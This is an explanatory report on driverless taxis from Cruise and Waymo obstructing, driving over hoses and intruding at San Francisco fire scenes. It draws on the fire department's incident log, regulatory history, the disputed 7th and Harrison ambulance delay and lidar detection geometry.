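# Robotaxi Stops and Interference at Emergency Scenes: The San Francisco Record and What Crash Statistics Miss

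## Driverless taxis in San Francisco and how they drive

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Two companies, Cruise, controlled by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, brought robotaxis to San Francisco. Cruise began selling driverless rides there in 2022 and lost its permits in October 2023, while Waymo still operates in the city. From 2022 to 2024, firefighters and reporters recorded these cars driving over fire hoses, passing through caution tape and stopping in front of fire engines. Few of these events were crashes, but they count as interference, which is any driving or stopping that delays, endangers or distracts emergency crews, with or without contact.

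### Permits and fleets

Both companies started with a person in the driver's seat. On 28 February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, allowed them to charge fares as long as a safety driver was aboard. Until then, they could carry passengers only as an unpaid test (CPUC, 2022). On 2 June, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) granted Cruise the state's first permit for paid rides with nobody at the wheel. The CPUC announcement limited the service to 30 cars on selected streets, at no more than 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

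The limits on free rides were looser. A separate CPUC permit let Waymo offer them without a driver anywhere in San Francisco, day or night, and by the summer of 2023 Cruise could do the same. SFCTA's *San Francisco’s Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a slide deck from the county transportation authority, puts the two companies' driving at 7 million miles in the year to November 2022, or only 0.2% of all miles driven in the city, assuming they drove only there. The slides label all of those miles driverless, but safety drivers were probably present for most of them, since The Frisc, a local news site, reports that each company reached its first million driverless miles in spring 2023.

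In December 2022 Cruise asked to sell driverless rides across the whole city at all hours. San Francisco's transport agencies protested. They wanted the commission to keep robotaxis out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let fleets grow only in set steps, and to publish performance data for 30 days before any expansion. Their evidence, which CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) summarizes, included interference with fire crews and 92 unplanned stops that callers had reported to 911 in seven months. (An unplanned stop is a halt in a travel lane, intersection or driveway that no traffic rule required; drivers stuck behind one tend to say that the car has stalled or frozen.)

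The commission twice delayed its decision while it sought better data on stalled cars and fire scenes, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*. By then, nearly 500 self-driving cars were on the streets every day, some with safety drivers, as Kerr reported for NPR in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*. At a public meeting in the week of the vote, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson objected, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles." Her department had filed dozens of incident reports.

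On 10 August 2023 the commission approved both companies' requests. The vote was three to one, according to *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Both companies could already run driverless cars throughout the city at all hours. The decision let them charge for the rides and set no limit on the number of cars. The commission agreed with the city that unplanned stops and bad encounters with fire crews were hazards. But it called the city's examples anecdotes and found them insufficient to change the outcome, although no rule required the companies to report such events. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded in the CPUC (2023) press release that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

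Cruise held the wider permit for less than eleven weeks. After several incidents in mid-August, including a collision with a fire truck on its way to a call, the company agreed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and fled, and a Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV gave as its reasons that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The statement does not mention fire scenes. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* links the suspension to Cruise's incomplete account of the October collision. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's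 robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

Waymo had about 200 cars on San Francisco's streets on a given day in June 2024. By September 2026, it had more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, according to Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides across California, a state record in the commission's data, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

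### Who regulates what

Three government bodies share authority over a robotaxi in San Francisco, and the city is not one of them.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces vehicle safety standards and collects crash reports. Its standards cover very little about driving. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Frisc that they cover things like headlights, airbags and tire pressure warnings, but not automated driving features. NHTSA can still open an investigation when cars on the road behave dangerously, as it did with Cruise in October 2023.

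The California DMV decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves. Each company applies with an operational design domain, the set of streets, hours, speeds and weather in which the car may do so. In a December 2021 filing, Cruise (2021) described the DMV's authority as covering equipment, performance standards and how a car reacts when it is outside that domain. The DMV can also withdraw permission immediately, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from California's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles or construction sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

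Before a company can carry the public, it needs a permit from the DMV and then a second one from the CPUC. The CPUC reviews the company's Passenger Safety Plan, which explains how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a person during the trip, and what happens if someone hostile gets in. In 2023, the CPUC did not require applicants to meet a threshold for driving performance.

San Francisco manages its own roads and curbs but has no say over who may run robotaxis on them. Los Angeles asked the commission to give cities a permitting role, but the commission refused to delegate its authority. It pointed out that cities and local police can enforce the vehicle code. That power was more limited when a car had no driver, and in October 2023 SFCTA still planned to ask the state for the power to cite robotaxis for moving violations.

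When the city brought its complaints about fire scenes to the commission, Cruise replied that the car's technical performance was the DMV's business. The commission largely accepted this and declined to change the operating domain the DMV had approved or to limit the fleet. It had the power to act, since it can modify, suspend or revoke any permit it grants, and it argued in its own resolution that passenger safety and public safety cannot be separated. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two state bodies' jurisdictions as overlapping, which seems the better reading. But no rule made approval depend on how a car behaves around a fire engine.

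### One double-parked van

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a robotaxi. It senses, predicts, plans and steers. Some newer designs train several of these functions together, but describing them separately is still the clearest way to explain what goes wrong. For example, getting past a delivery van double-parked on a two-way street involves all four.

The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. If a pulse returns after 200 billionths of a second, it has traveled about 60 meters, so the surface it bounced off is 30 meters away. Many pulses together produce a three-dimensional set of points. Radar adds the speed of whatever it hits, and the cameras pick up color, lettering and blinking hazard lights. The perception system turns this data into a list of objects with their positions and types.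 Here it groups a few thousand points into a box and lists a stationary van blocking most of the lane.

Perception systems recognize vans easily because their training data contain many of them. A fire hose lying flat produces only a thin line of sensor points barely above the asphalt, and caution tape produces even fewer points. An unrecognized object is anything the system misses, misclassifies, or detects without determining what it means for driving. The last kind of failure can happen even with a very good sensor, because a system may detect a strip of yellow plastic accurately and still have nothing that links it to the instruction to keep out.

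The prediction stage estimates what everything on the list will do over the next few seconds. The van might stay put or pull out, and a courier might step from behind it. It matters whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue for a traffic light, because the car should pass a parked van but stay behind a waiting one. Prediction can fail even with familiar objects. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. The system had detected the truck but, by the company's account, wrongly predicted its motion. Shortly before its suspension, Cruise changed how its cars predicted the behavior of emergency vehicles and made them slow down on detecting a siren, according to Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023).

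The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. It rejects possible paths that risk a collision or break a firm rule, and ranks the rest. To get around the van, the car has to cross the center line, so the planner needs a long enough gap in oncoming traffic. If it finds one, the car edges out, passes the van and returns to its lane. If a bus fills the other lane, the car waits.

Someone watching from the sidewalk cannot tell why a robotaxi is waiting behind a stopped van. Its software may have misclassified the van as queuing traffic, or it may have interpreted the scene correctly but found no permitted path. Similarly, when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, the stop alone is not evidence that the car failed to recognize the engine.

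When the wait is long, the system can call remote assistance staff, who answer queries from the car or suggest a path while the car's software keeps control of the driving. Once someone has looked at the camera images and confirmed that the van is parked, the planner can treat it as an obstacle to go around. These calls are routine. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides.

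Sometimes the answer does not help or does not arrive. The car should then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. The best place to stop is at a curb, but on a narrow street with a van ahead and traffic behind, the car may stop in the middle of the lane. A sensible wait then becomes an unplanned stop, which lasts until the remote staff find a way out or someone gets in and switches the car to manual mode, which lets a person in the driver's seat drive it as an ordinary car. If no collision occurs during the stop, there is no crash to report.

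### What firefighters need from a street

Fire crews work in the roadway and need more from it than ordinary traffic rules provide. A ladder truck has to park close to the building, with room at its sides for stabilizing legs and clear space above for the ladder to swing. A car stopped there can keep the ladder from reaching an upper window. Hoses run from hydrant to engine and from engine to door, often across every lane. They carry pressurized water to firefighters inside the building, and a tire that rolls onto one can restrict the flow or damage the hose.

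Emergency crews need clear space well beyond the fire itself. A car stopped across a station driveway delays an engine before it has left, and Nicholson's rule of thumb was that a fire can double in size in a minute. Ambulances need a way out as well as a way in, and later arrivals can easily box them in on streets with one usable lane, which are common in San Francisco. On Julian Avenue, in the Mission District, a stopped Waymo blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to a medical emergency. The crew had to back out and drive around the block, which delayed them by four minutes according to department records.

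In 2023 the city's fire, police and transport departments gave the companies a list of requests, which SFCTA reproduces. They asked that robotaxis avoid active emergency scenes and the areas around fire stations, keep a greater distance from crews and equipment, and leave faster if they did enter a scene. They also asked for a way for firefighters to move the cars themselves, and for the cars to respond better to people directing traffic by hand. A human driver who turns into a fire scene by mistake can usually correct the error after one shout from a firefighter. On 10 August 2023, the day of the commission's vote, a fire crew at 24th and Valencia Streets, trying to talk to a robotaxi's remote staff through the car's speaker, asked them to turn up the volume and then to move the car.

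## What the fire department wrote down

The San Francisco Fire Department wanted an officer to write a report when a robotaxi got in a crew's way. Its *Unusual Occurrence* file contains 76 of these reports, with most names blacked out, about events from April 2022 to 21 August 2023. The file is a log of complaints by people who had other work to do. Much of what reporters published about robotaxis at fire scenes came from it.

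### From the officer to headquarters

The oldest entry concerns 5 April 2022. At 4:06 a.m., Engine 12 was heading east on 17th Street to an active fire, lights and siren on, when it came up behind a garbage truck in its lane. The engine would normally have pulled around the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped alongside it, blocking the street. The engine waited until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck.

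An officer describes such an event in an Unusual Occurrence report, a short numbered statement addressed to the chief of department. The officer files it under section 1128 of the department's rules, which deals with unusual matters. A computer system sends the report up through the battalion and division chiefs to headquarters, and everyone along the way can add a note, return it for corrections or close it.

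Most of the notes in the San Francisco Fire Department file read only "Contents noted." Others show growing frustration. After a car drove over hoses in June 2022, one superior predicted that the cars were going to hurt someone, and another asked a colleague to make clear to Cruise how serious this was. In January 2023 a superior wrote that a car stopping on a hose should be grounds to end the program. Probably the most important note is on a form dated 26 April 2023. Its writer believed that many more incidents were going unreported and was telling battalion chiefs to make sure crews reported them. The second person to read the form after that added, "number 3 today!" Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, quoted both remarks when it published the first 15 or so reports that spring.

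On 5 June 2023 headquarters sent out an email about robotaxi reports, and many later forms cite that email. Two days later a new form, headed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", appears in the file. The changeover did not go smoothly. A report from Station 2 came back that week because it was on the wrong form, Engine 18's officer had to refile an accident report eleven days after the accident, and a ladder truck's officer was still using the old form on 14 August.

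The old form was nearly all free text. The new one has boxes for the date, time, location, company, number of cars, license plates, whether the crew contacted the company, and how long the company took to respond, followed by space for a narrative. A shorter version drops several of these. Neither version has a box for damage, the length of the delay, or whether the fire vehicle had its warning lights on. The lights matter because drivers have to give way to a fire truck on a Code 3 run (lights and siren on) but not to one returning to the station without them. On a June form about a truck backing into Station 11, a superior had to ask whether the lights were on. Several officers volunteer the same details in much the same order (contact with city property, damage, passengers aboard, a pickup or drop-off in progress), so the June email probably asked for them.

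The "Contacted Company?" box may be the least useful one on the new form, because "No" does not reliably mean that nobody reached the company. The full version of the form covers 34 incidents in the San Francisco Fire Department file. Officers answered "No" for 23 of them and "Yes" for eight, and left three blank. Many of the crews that answered "No" were driving to a call and went around the car. But at Silver and Topeka Avenues on 21 August, the officer answered "No", entered a response time anyway, and described a Cruise technician coming to help remove the car. At Cesar Chavez and Kansas Streets, the answer was "No" although a police officer had tried to contact the company. The response times are too inconsistent for an average to be meaningful. They range from a few minutes to "1 Day", which was entered because a Waymo employee telephoned the fire station the following afternoon to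 ask what had happened.

### The published counts

The department had recorded 39 incidents in 2023 by late June, according to SFist (2023), which credits the Los Angeles Times. On 7 August the city told a state meeting that it had about 50 written reports for the year, according to *CPUC Status Conference*, a slide deck by the fire chief and officials from three city departments (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). Mission Local (2023), in an article published on the eve of the commission's vote, put the total at 55 as of 8 August. Around the start of September the department cited more than 70 cases, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023).

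These numbers are more consistent than they look. If forms about the same event are merged, the file contains 54 incidents up to 6 August 2023, three of them from 2022. The file omits one report quoted by Mission Local, about a firefighter who smashed a Cruise car's window on 22 January 2023. Adding it gives exactly 55 incidents in total and 52 for 2023, close to the city's "about 50". By 21 August the total is 68, or 69 with the smashed window. "More than 70" could be a count of forms rather than events, or include a few incidents from the last days of August.

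In the same slides, Nicholson and colleagues wrote that the city had received reports of almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, and they thought this was probably a fraction of the real number. The figure covers trouble of every kind, including cars that blocked buses or ordinary traffic. A later deck by two transport agency officials, *Introduction to SFMTA Autonomous Vehicle Policy Work* (Friedlander and Ashour, 2023), lists the sources of such reports as 911 calls, city staff, the press and social media. The 600 and the 55 therefore measure different things, and neither is a count of what the cars did. Only the companies could supply that count, and they had not disclosed it.

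No total appears to be public for the last months of 2023 or for 2024, when Waymo was the only one of the two companies still carrying passengers in the city. The file is the best record, but this gap limits what it can show about the present. Of its 68 incidents, 46 involve Cruise, which has since left the business, and 21 involve Waymo. In the remaining incident, the officer did not name the company.

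### Five categories

The commission called the 7 August meeting partly to find out how many times an unexpected stop by a driverless car had kept a first responder from working. The city said it could not give a total. Instead, Nicholson and colleagues offered their roughly 50 reports and described five kinds of interference, two involving stops and three involving driving.

Obstructing travel to an emergency is the most familiar kind, as when a Waymo and a ladder truck met head-on in a single-lane street. Obstructing a station means keeping a crew from leaving or returning, which happened to Station 2 twice within three days in June. Intrusion covers cars that enter a working scene. On 5 August, at the Legion of Honor museum, a Waymo stopped between a burning car and the fire engine, so the crew had to carry a charged hose (one filled with pressurized water) around the Waymo. A contact or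 near miss involves people or equipment. On 13 July, a Cruise car that never slowed down narrowly missed a firefighter who was spotting for a ladder truck as it backed into its station. The last category is unpredictable driving near a response. On 6 August, a Cruise car kept reversing and moving forward behind an engine at a building alarm on Waller Street.

That car also kept a ladder truck from getting into position, so the incident would fit just as well under obstruction or intrusion. The categories overlap, and the slides don't give a count for any of them. The categories describe what happened to the firefighters, which suited an argument to a regulator about public safety, but an engineer would want to know why the car did it. By October the city was sorting its examples differently, into intrusions that affected essential equipment and obstructions at the edge of a scene. Friedlander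 and Ashour also proposed that low-impact events might be leading indicators, or early warnings of crashes too rare to measure yet, but the slides leave that to be tested.

One improvement the city wanted, listed in the August deck, does point to a cause: "better perception of caution tape, cones & wires". That raises the question of how much of the trouble came from such objects.

### The 68 incidents by what went wrong

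The counts in this section are our own and start from the 76 forms in the San Francisco Fire Department file. Eight forms repeat an event covered by another, often because an officer filed both the short and the full version, which leaves 68 incidents.

Each incident appears in only one row of the table below. It goes in the objects row if a car drove over, onto or through a hose, caution tape, a fallen wire or a coned-off area, or if the officer wrote that the car was about to and somebody physically stopped it. Any other incident counts as a stop if the car held up or hampered the crew by standing in the way or moving back and forth in the way. The remaining incidents count as driving, and involve cars that moved toward people or fire vehicles, failed to yield, or tried to push through.

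| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Car drove over, onto or through a hose, tape, wire or coned-off area, or somebody stopped it from doing so | 7 |
| Car stood in the way at a scene, or where crews were positioning for one | 25 |
| Car stood in the way elsewhere on the street | 13 |
| Car stood in the way at a fire station | 7 |
| Car drove toward, past or into the path of crews or their vehicles | 16 |
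| Total | 68 |

In four of the seven object cases, a car drove over or stopped on a hose. In another, a firefighter kept a car off a hose. One involved caution tape and a fallen wire, and in the last, a car entered a coned-off training drill. The 22 January incident, in which a car's window was smashed, would be an eighth case, because the firefighter wrote that the car was going to run over the hoses.

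Four more incidents could arguably be counted. On Missouri Street on 21 March, two Waymos came fast up a lane that a crew had reopened beside a fallen tree. The crew had put up tape, but the officer did not record where, so it may not have been near the cars' path. On Sacramento Street on 20 April, a Cruise car inched toward firefighters and a supply hose until the crew blocked its front tire. Another stopped just short of a hose on Pine Street six days later, and in July one pulled up in front of a ladder truck that had cones alongside it. With all four, the total is 11. Of the 68 incidents, 10 to 16% therefore involved objects like these, while 45, or about two thirds, were stops.

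Another reader would classify a few cases differently. On Fillmore Street on 26 April, a Cruise car tried to squeeze past two fire vehicles, honked at the firefighter who stepped in front of it, and then froze. It is listed as a stop at a scene but could equally be listed as bad driving. A case on Hyde Street in June perhaps should not be in the table, because the car had a person in the driver's seat, who waved and smiled but did not pull forward. Changes like these would not alter the order of the three main groups.

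But seven is the minimum number of recognition failures, because a car can detect an object and still miss what it means for driving. Twice in two days in August, a Cruise car stopped within 10 feet of the back of a ladder truck, too close for the crew to pull out the ladders. The forms don't show whether the cars had failed to recognize that firefighters needed that space or had found no permitted way out.

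### 14 August 2023 at 7th and Harrison

The most serious entry in the file concerns a pedestrian who died. At about 10:50 p.m. on 14 August 2023, four days after the commission's vote, the ambulance Medic 87 was on a call to 7th and Harrison Streets, where a vehicle had hit him. Harrison Street has four one-way lanes there. The man lay in the two left lanes, and Engine 1 had parked across them to shield him from traffic. A police car was there too. He was deeply unconscious and gasping, with no pulse in his limbs, and police officers had put a tourniquet on his left leg.

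The San Francisco Fire Department file contains two forms from Medic 87. In the one dated 15 August, the writer stated that two stopped Cruise cars blocked the only open lanes and at first kept the ambulance from leaving, and that "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor" outcome. According to the more detailed form of 17 August, both cars were still in the two right lanes while the crew loaded the patient, and police officers had tried and failed to take manual control of them. The crew then had to find an officer to move the police car, which delayed the ambulance further. Hospital staff pronounced the patient dead 20 to 30 minutes after he arrived.

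Cruise denied that its cars had impeded the ambulance and shared video with The New York Times. According to the newspaper's description of the video, one Cruise car appeared to leave before the crew had loaded the patient. The other stayed in the right lane until after the ambulance had gone. Several vehicles, including another ambulance, passed the second car on its right, and Medic 87 passed it about 90 seconds after loading the patient. Nicholson, the fire chief, replied that "seconds matter" and that the problem was that responders could not reach the patient.

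A city bus hit the man, though early coverage, including KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*, reported that it was a car. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* recounts that the 69-year-old had fallen to the ground behind the bus, and that neither the driver nor the passengers seemed to notice that it had struck him. The fire chief and the transport agency then issued a joint statement saying that the chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs" and that press reports had relied on an internal report by one staff member at the scene.

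The statement, at least as Gizmodo quotes it, declines to attribute the death to Cruise but does not clear the company of fault or rule out that the delay contributed. It is compatible with thinking that Cruise's cars delayed the crew. Some readers took it to mean more. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, has an entry, *Incident 563*, whose title says that later reports "clear Cruise of fault". An editors' note to the entry adds that city officials said the delay had not contributed to the death.

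Nobody disputes that the bus caused the fatal injuries, or that at least one Cruise car stood in a lane of Harrison Street until the ambulance had left. If the video is complete, it contradicts the claim that both cars were blocking the street during loading, and it limits the delay after loading to about 90 seconds, some of which any ambulance crew would need before driving off. The video is less useful for judging the chief's complaint, which was about reaching the patient, and Cruise had an obvious interest in how it looked. On 16 August a superior noted on the earlier form that the medical branch was trying to find out how long the cars had stood there and how long the ambulance had waited, but the file contains no answer.

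It is even harder to tell whether the delay affected the man's chances. The only medical opinion in the file comes from the paramedics, who gave no figure for the delay. A patient in that condition might well have died even if the street had been clear. The case is reasonable evidence that a stopped robotaxi complicated a rescue, but it was a mistake to present it as a death caused by a robotaxi, because the evidence for that is poor.

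### Gaps and errors in the log

Firefighters have little time for paperwork at a fire. "No photos, we were going to work at a working fire," one officer wrote on a July form. Another apologized for reporting six days late, having forgotten about the robotaxi while dealing with a building alarm and a broken sprinkler. Many encounters with robotaxis must have gone unrecorded. The San Francisco Fire Department file has no entries between mid-June 2022 and late January 2023.

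The file also lacks some events that other sources document well. Mission Local describes police body-camera footage from 9 February 2023 that shows a Waymo creeping toward a charged hose at a fatal explosion in the Sunset District. The file has no form for that incident. It also has none for the collision between a Cruise car and a fire truck in the Tenderloin on the night of 17 August 2023, after which the car's passenger left in an ambulance (Fortune, 2023). The department may have recorded that crash elsewhere, as an ordinary traffic accident. If so, the file is least complete for the kind of event that does appear in crash statistics.

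Other pressures pushed the count up. The file has one incident for January 2023, six for March, nine each for April and May, 13 for June, eight for July and 19 for the first three weeks of August. Over those months the fleets grew and the cars moved into daytime traffic, but from late April superiors were also telling crews to report more, and the August peak spans the commission's vote. Mission Local observed in the spring that incidents were happening more often, getting written up more often, or both. The forms don't show how much each contributed. A few crews were also unusually diligent about reporting, met robotaxis unusually often, or both. Truck 3 accounts for eight of the 68 incidents, and Truck 12 for four in twelve days. Truck 3 is one of the busiest ladder trucks in the country, according to Nicholson and colleagues, so it had more chances than most to meet a robotaxi.

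The department was not a neutral observer either. In April 2023 a superior suggested, in a note on one of the forms, a formal letter asking the state to end the program, and by August the reports were the chief's main evidence against expansion. That does not make the reports false, and officers often recorded facts that weakened their own complaint, such as a false alarm or a hose that survived undamaged. Reports in which the officer's own vehicle had an accident call for more caution. On 12 June Engine 18 backed into a parked car, and its officer blamed a Cruise car for distracting one of the people guiding the engine. In August a rescue vehicle and an SUV collided while the rescue crew was passing a stopped Waymo. Both explanations are plausible, but an officer might also offer them to excuse the crew's driving.

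Officers could not see what a car's software had registered, so anything on a form about what a car detected or was trying to do is guesswork. The officer on Clay Street reasonably concluded that two Cruise cars had not detected a heavy wire, because they kept dragging it up the hill. Another officer wrote that the cars had become more aggressive because they were learning traffic patterns, but the form contains no evidence for this. The companies had sensor logs and video that could have settled many of these points. Reporters saw some video from 7th and Harrison, which supported part of the paramedics' account and contradicted another part, but one case is not enough to judge how accurate the other accounts are.

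The forms also contain mistakes. The Clay Street form dates the event to 2022, a year too early. A form of 9 May records a Cruise representative arriving more than two hours before the car ran over the hose. Two forms about Waller Street give different times, 1:29 and 11:29. Scanning has added more errors to the searchable text of the San Francisco Fire Department file. That text appears to put nine Waymos in a stop on Interstate 280, though the officer describes one. It also misspells Cruise as "Crise" and "Cruze", so a search for the company's name misses some of its cars. In one superior's proposal, "sue a tation" is presumably "issue a citation". Times and plate numbers therefore need checking against the page images before they are quoted.

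The fire department's form is sometimes a better source than the city's slides. The slides date the crew's shouted exchange with a robotaxi at 24th and Valencia to 10 August 2023. The file has no form for that corner on that day, but it has one for the next afternoon that appears to describe the same event. It records a ladder truck on Valencia Street, a Cruise car across 24th Street and a crew talking to the company through the window. The form's dispatch number begins with 23223, for the 223rd day of 2023, which was 11 August.

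## Hoses, tape, wires and cones: objects the cars drove into or over

The fire department's file includes seven incidents with hoses, tape, wires or cones. Of the incidents in the file, these best fit the popular idea that robotaxis can't recognize what is in front of them, but the written accounts rarely prove that this was the problem. A car that drives over a hose may not have detected it, or may have identified it correctly and driven on anyway. The cars' behavior just before and after contact gives some clues, and Waymo has published partial explanations of similar failures since 2024.

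### Hoses

Shortly before midnight on 12 June 2022, Engine 14 was supplying another engine through large charged hoses that lay across the street at Anza Street and Funston Avenue. A driverless car drove west along Anza and stopped in front of the hoses. It then accelerated to between 10 and 15 mph, drove over them and continued to the traffic light at Park Presidio. The engine's crew and a police officer directing traffic saw it. Nobody was hurt, and the hoses stayed intact.

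The officer's account in the San Francisco Fire Department file does not name the company. A superior attributed the incident to Cruise in a note, and three city agencies did the same in a letter to the CPUC, according to Highways News' *San Francisco officials warn of safety dangers caused by driverless vehicles*. The agencies pointed out that California Vehicle Code section 21708 forbids driving over a hose that a fire department is using.

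Their letter also covers the Cruise car whose window a firefighter smashed on Hayes Street in January 2023. It gives the date as 21 January, a day earlier than the fire department's report. Highways News introduces the story by saying that the car was across a hose, but in the passage it quotes, the agencies wrote only that the car approached the hoses while firefighters tried to hold it back.

On 24 January, a crew was putting out a sidewalk fire at Laguna and Hayes Streets, with their engine in the middle of the street and its emergency lights on. A Cruise car approached quickly and stopped on the hose, between the engine and the crew. The firefighters could not move the car. After the officer reached an operator through its intercom, it took another five minutes to get the car off the hose.

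The Waymo at the Sunset District explosion on 9 February moved much more slowly. In the body-camera footage that Mission Local describes, an officer tells the car to stay, lights a road flare and sets it in front of the car, but the car keeps inching toward the hose. Officers eventually got it into park in the middle of the intersection.

The most expensive of these incidents happened in daylight on 9 May, outside Station 2. A Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose, a shutoff valve and a wye (the metal fitting that splits one hose line into two) in the street. It stopped when firefighters walked up to it. A superior estimated the damage at several thousand dollars and asked a colleague where to send the bill. By late June the department had a contact at Cruise for an insurance claim.

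At Haight and Steiner Streets on 28 June, the driver of Engine 36 stood in front of a Waymo heading for a charged 3-inch hose. The car stopped, then crept forward. The driver banged on the window, tried spoken commands and then put a wheel chock under a tire. The Waymo drove over the chock, made a U-turn and left. The officer recorded no contact with the hose.

On 21 August, Engine 42's crew was fighting a car fire at Silver and Topeka Avenues with a 1¾-inch hose. Other drivers saw the scene and turned around. A Cruise car came up very fast, ran over the hose and stopped just short of the engine, which had its emergency lights on. The hose was undamaged.

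### Tape, cones and wet concrete

During a storm on 21 March 2023, falling trees pulled down trolleybus wires along Clay Street. Muni, the city's transit operator, cut the power, but the wire still lay on the ground in places and curved up to the next pole. Engine 41's crew closed the block between Hyde and Leavenworth Streets with caution tape and folding warning signs.

Two Cruise cars drove uphill through tape at Hyde, caught a wire on their roof equipment and continued through a second line of tape at Leavenworth. The wire tightened as the street climbed, and both cars stopped in the intersection. Two Cruise employees took manual control and backed the cars half a block down the hill to free them. An officer's photographs show the tape and a sandwich board wrapped around one of the cars.

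Cruise told ABC7 News that some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines" because of the storm damage, and that some had then driven on by themselves. It is unclear from The Drive's report whether the cars ignored the tape or could not detect it.

On 14 April, crews at a training drill outside Station 14 had set out traffic cones and posted people to watch the road. One of the two reports in the San Francisco Fire Department file says only that a self-driving car passed a hose in use, pulled over and stopped. The other identifies it as a Cruise car and says it stopped at the cones, then drove into the work area and through the stream of water. If the second report is right, the stop at the cones could help explain why the car drove in.

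Four months later, on 15 August, a Cruise car drove into wet concrete at a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue, between Fillmore and Steiner Streets. Mihalascu (2023), in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*, reports that its front wheels sank after a short distance. Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) reports that cones marked off the site and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block. A resident who photographed the car said it had mistaken the concrete for a road.

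### Four possible failures

The resident may have been right, but other explanations are also possible. An automated driving system can fail to respond properly to a hose or a line of tape for four main reasons.

The sensors may miss an object. If they detect it, the perception software may discard the data as noise or part of the ground, or it may misclassify the object, treating a hose as a speed bump or tape as litter, for instance. The system may also identify the object correctly but fail to recognize what it means for driving, for example, that tape across a street closes the road.

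These failures need different repairs. If the sensors miss an object, the car may need more or better sensors, but if the perception software discards it, the filtering needs to change. If the software assigns the wrong type, more training examples can correct that. None of these repairs helps if the planner has no rule against crossing fire hoses, or gives something else priority over that rule.

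### What lidar picks up from a hose

Simple geometry shows why thin objects are hard to detect. The values below are illustrative assumptions, not Cruise or Waymo sensor specifications.

Lidar sends out pulses in rows, one above another. If neighboring rows are 0.2 degrees apart, the vertical gap between them is the distance times the tangent of 0.2 degrees (about 0.0035), or 10.5 cm at 30 meters, 7 cm at 20 meters and 3.5 cm at 10 meters. A charged 3-inch hose stands about 8 cm high, a 1¾-inch hose about 4.5 cm, and a trolley wire is roughly 1 cm thick. Dividing an object's height by the gap gives the average number of rows that land on it in one sweep.

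| Object lying or hanging across the road | At 30 m | At 20 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch charged hose (8 cm) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1¾-inch hose (4.5 cm) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Wire (1 cm) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 30 meters, about one sweep in four misses even the large hose. A car traveling at 25 mph covers 11 meters a second. Braking firmly, at 4 meters per second squared, it needs about 16 meters to stop, plus five or six more for half a second of processing, so it has to start reacting when the hose is still a little over 20 meters away. At that distance, each sweep returns about one row of points from the large hose, and about four sweeps in ten miss the small one.

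At ten sweeps a second, though, the lidar would complete about nine sweeps as the car moved from 30 to 20 meters away from a hose, and the rows would land at slightly different heights each time. A hose across the street also produces a long line of points within a row, which is easier to pick out than a single point. Cameras may show it too. The sensors are therefore unlikely to miss a large hose completely, at least at close range, but they could quite plausibly miss a wire.

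Filtering is the bigger problem for a hose. Most of what lidar picks up in front of a car is road, so perception software commonly estimates where the ground is and discards points close to it. If it discards all points within 10 cm of the ground, an 8 cm hose disappears at every distance, however good the sensor. If the margin is 5 cm, only the top 3 cm of the hose remains, and that gets less than one row of lidar points per sweep even at 10 meters.

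With a much smaller margin, a car on San Francisco's hills could mistake the road for an obstacle and brake. If the software misjudges the road's slope by half a degree, its estimate of the ground's height is off by almost 9 cm at 10 meters.

The wire on Clay Street was difficult in another way. Trolley wires run along the street, so the cars may have approached this one nearly end on, as a thin line rising ahead of them. Each lidar row would then have hit it at a single point, if at all. Rain, dust and exhaust also produce scattered points, and the perception software has to discard many of those to avoid stopping for nothing, so it can easily discard a wire's points too.

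### What the cars' behavior reveals

The incidents on Anza Street, Clay Street and Silver Avenue happened at night, but the car outside Station 2 drove over the hoses at 3:55 p.m., so darkness does not explain all of them.

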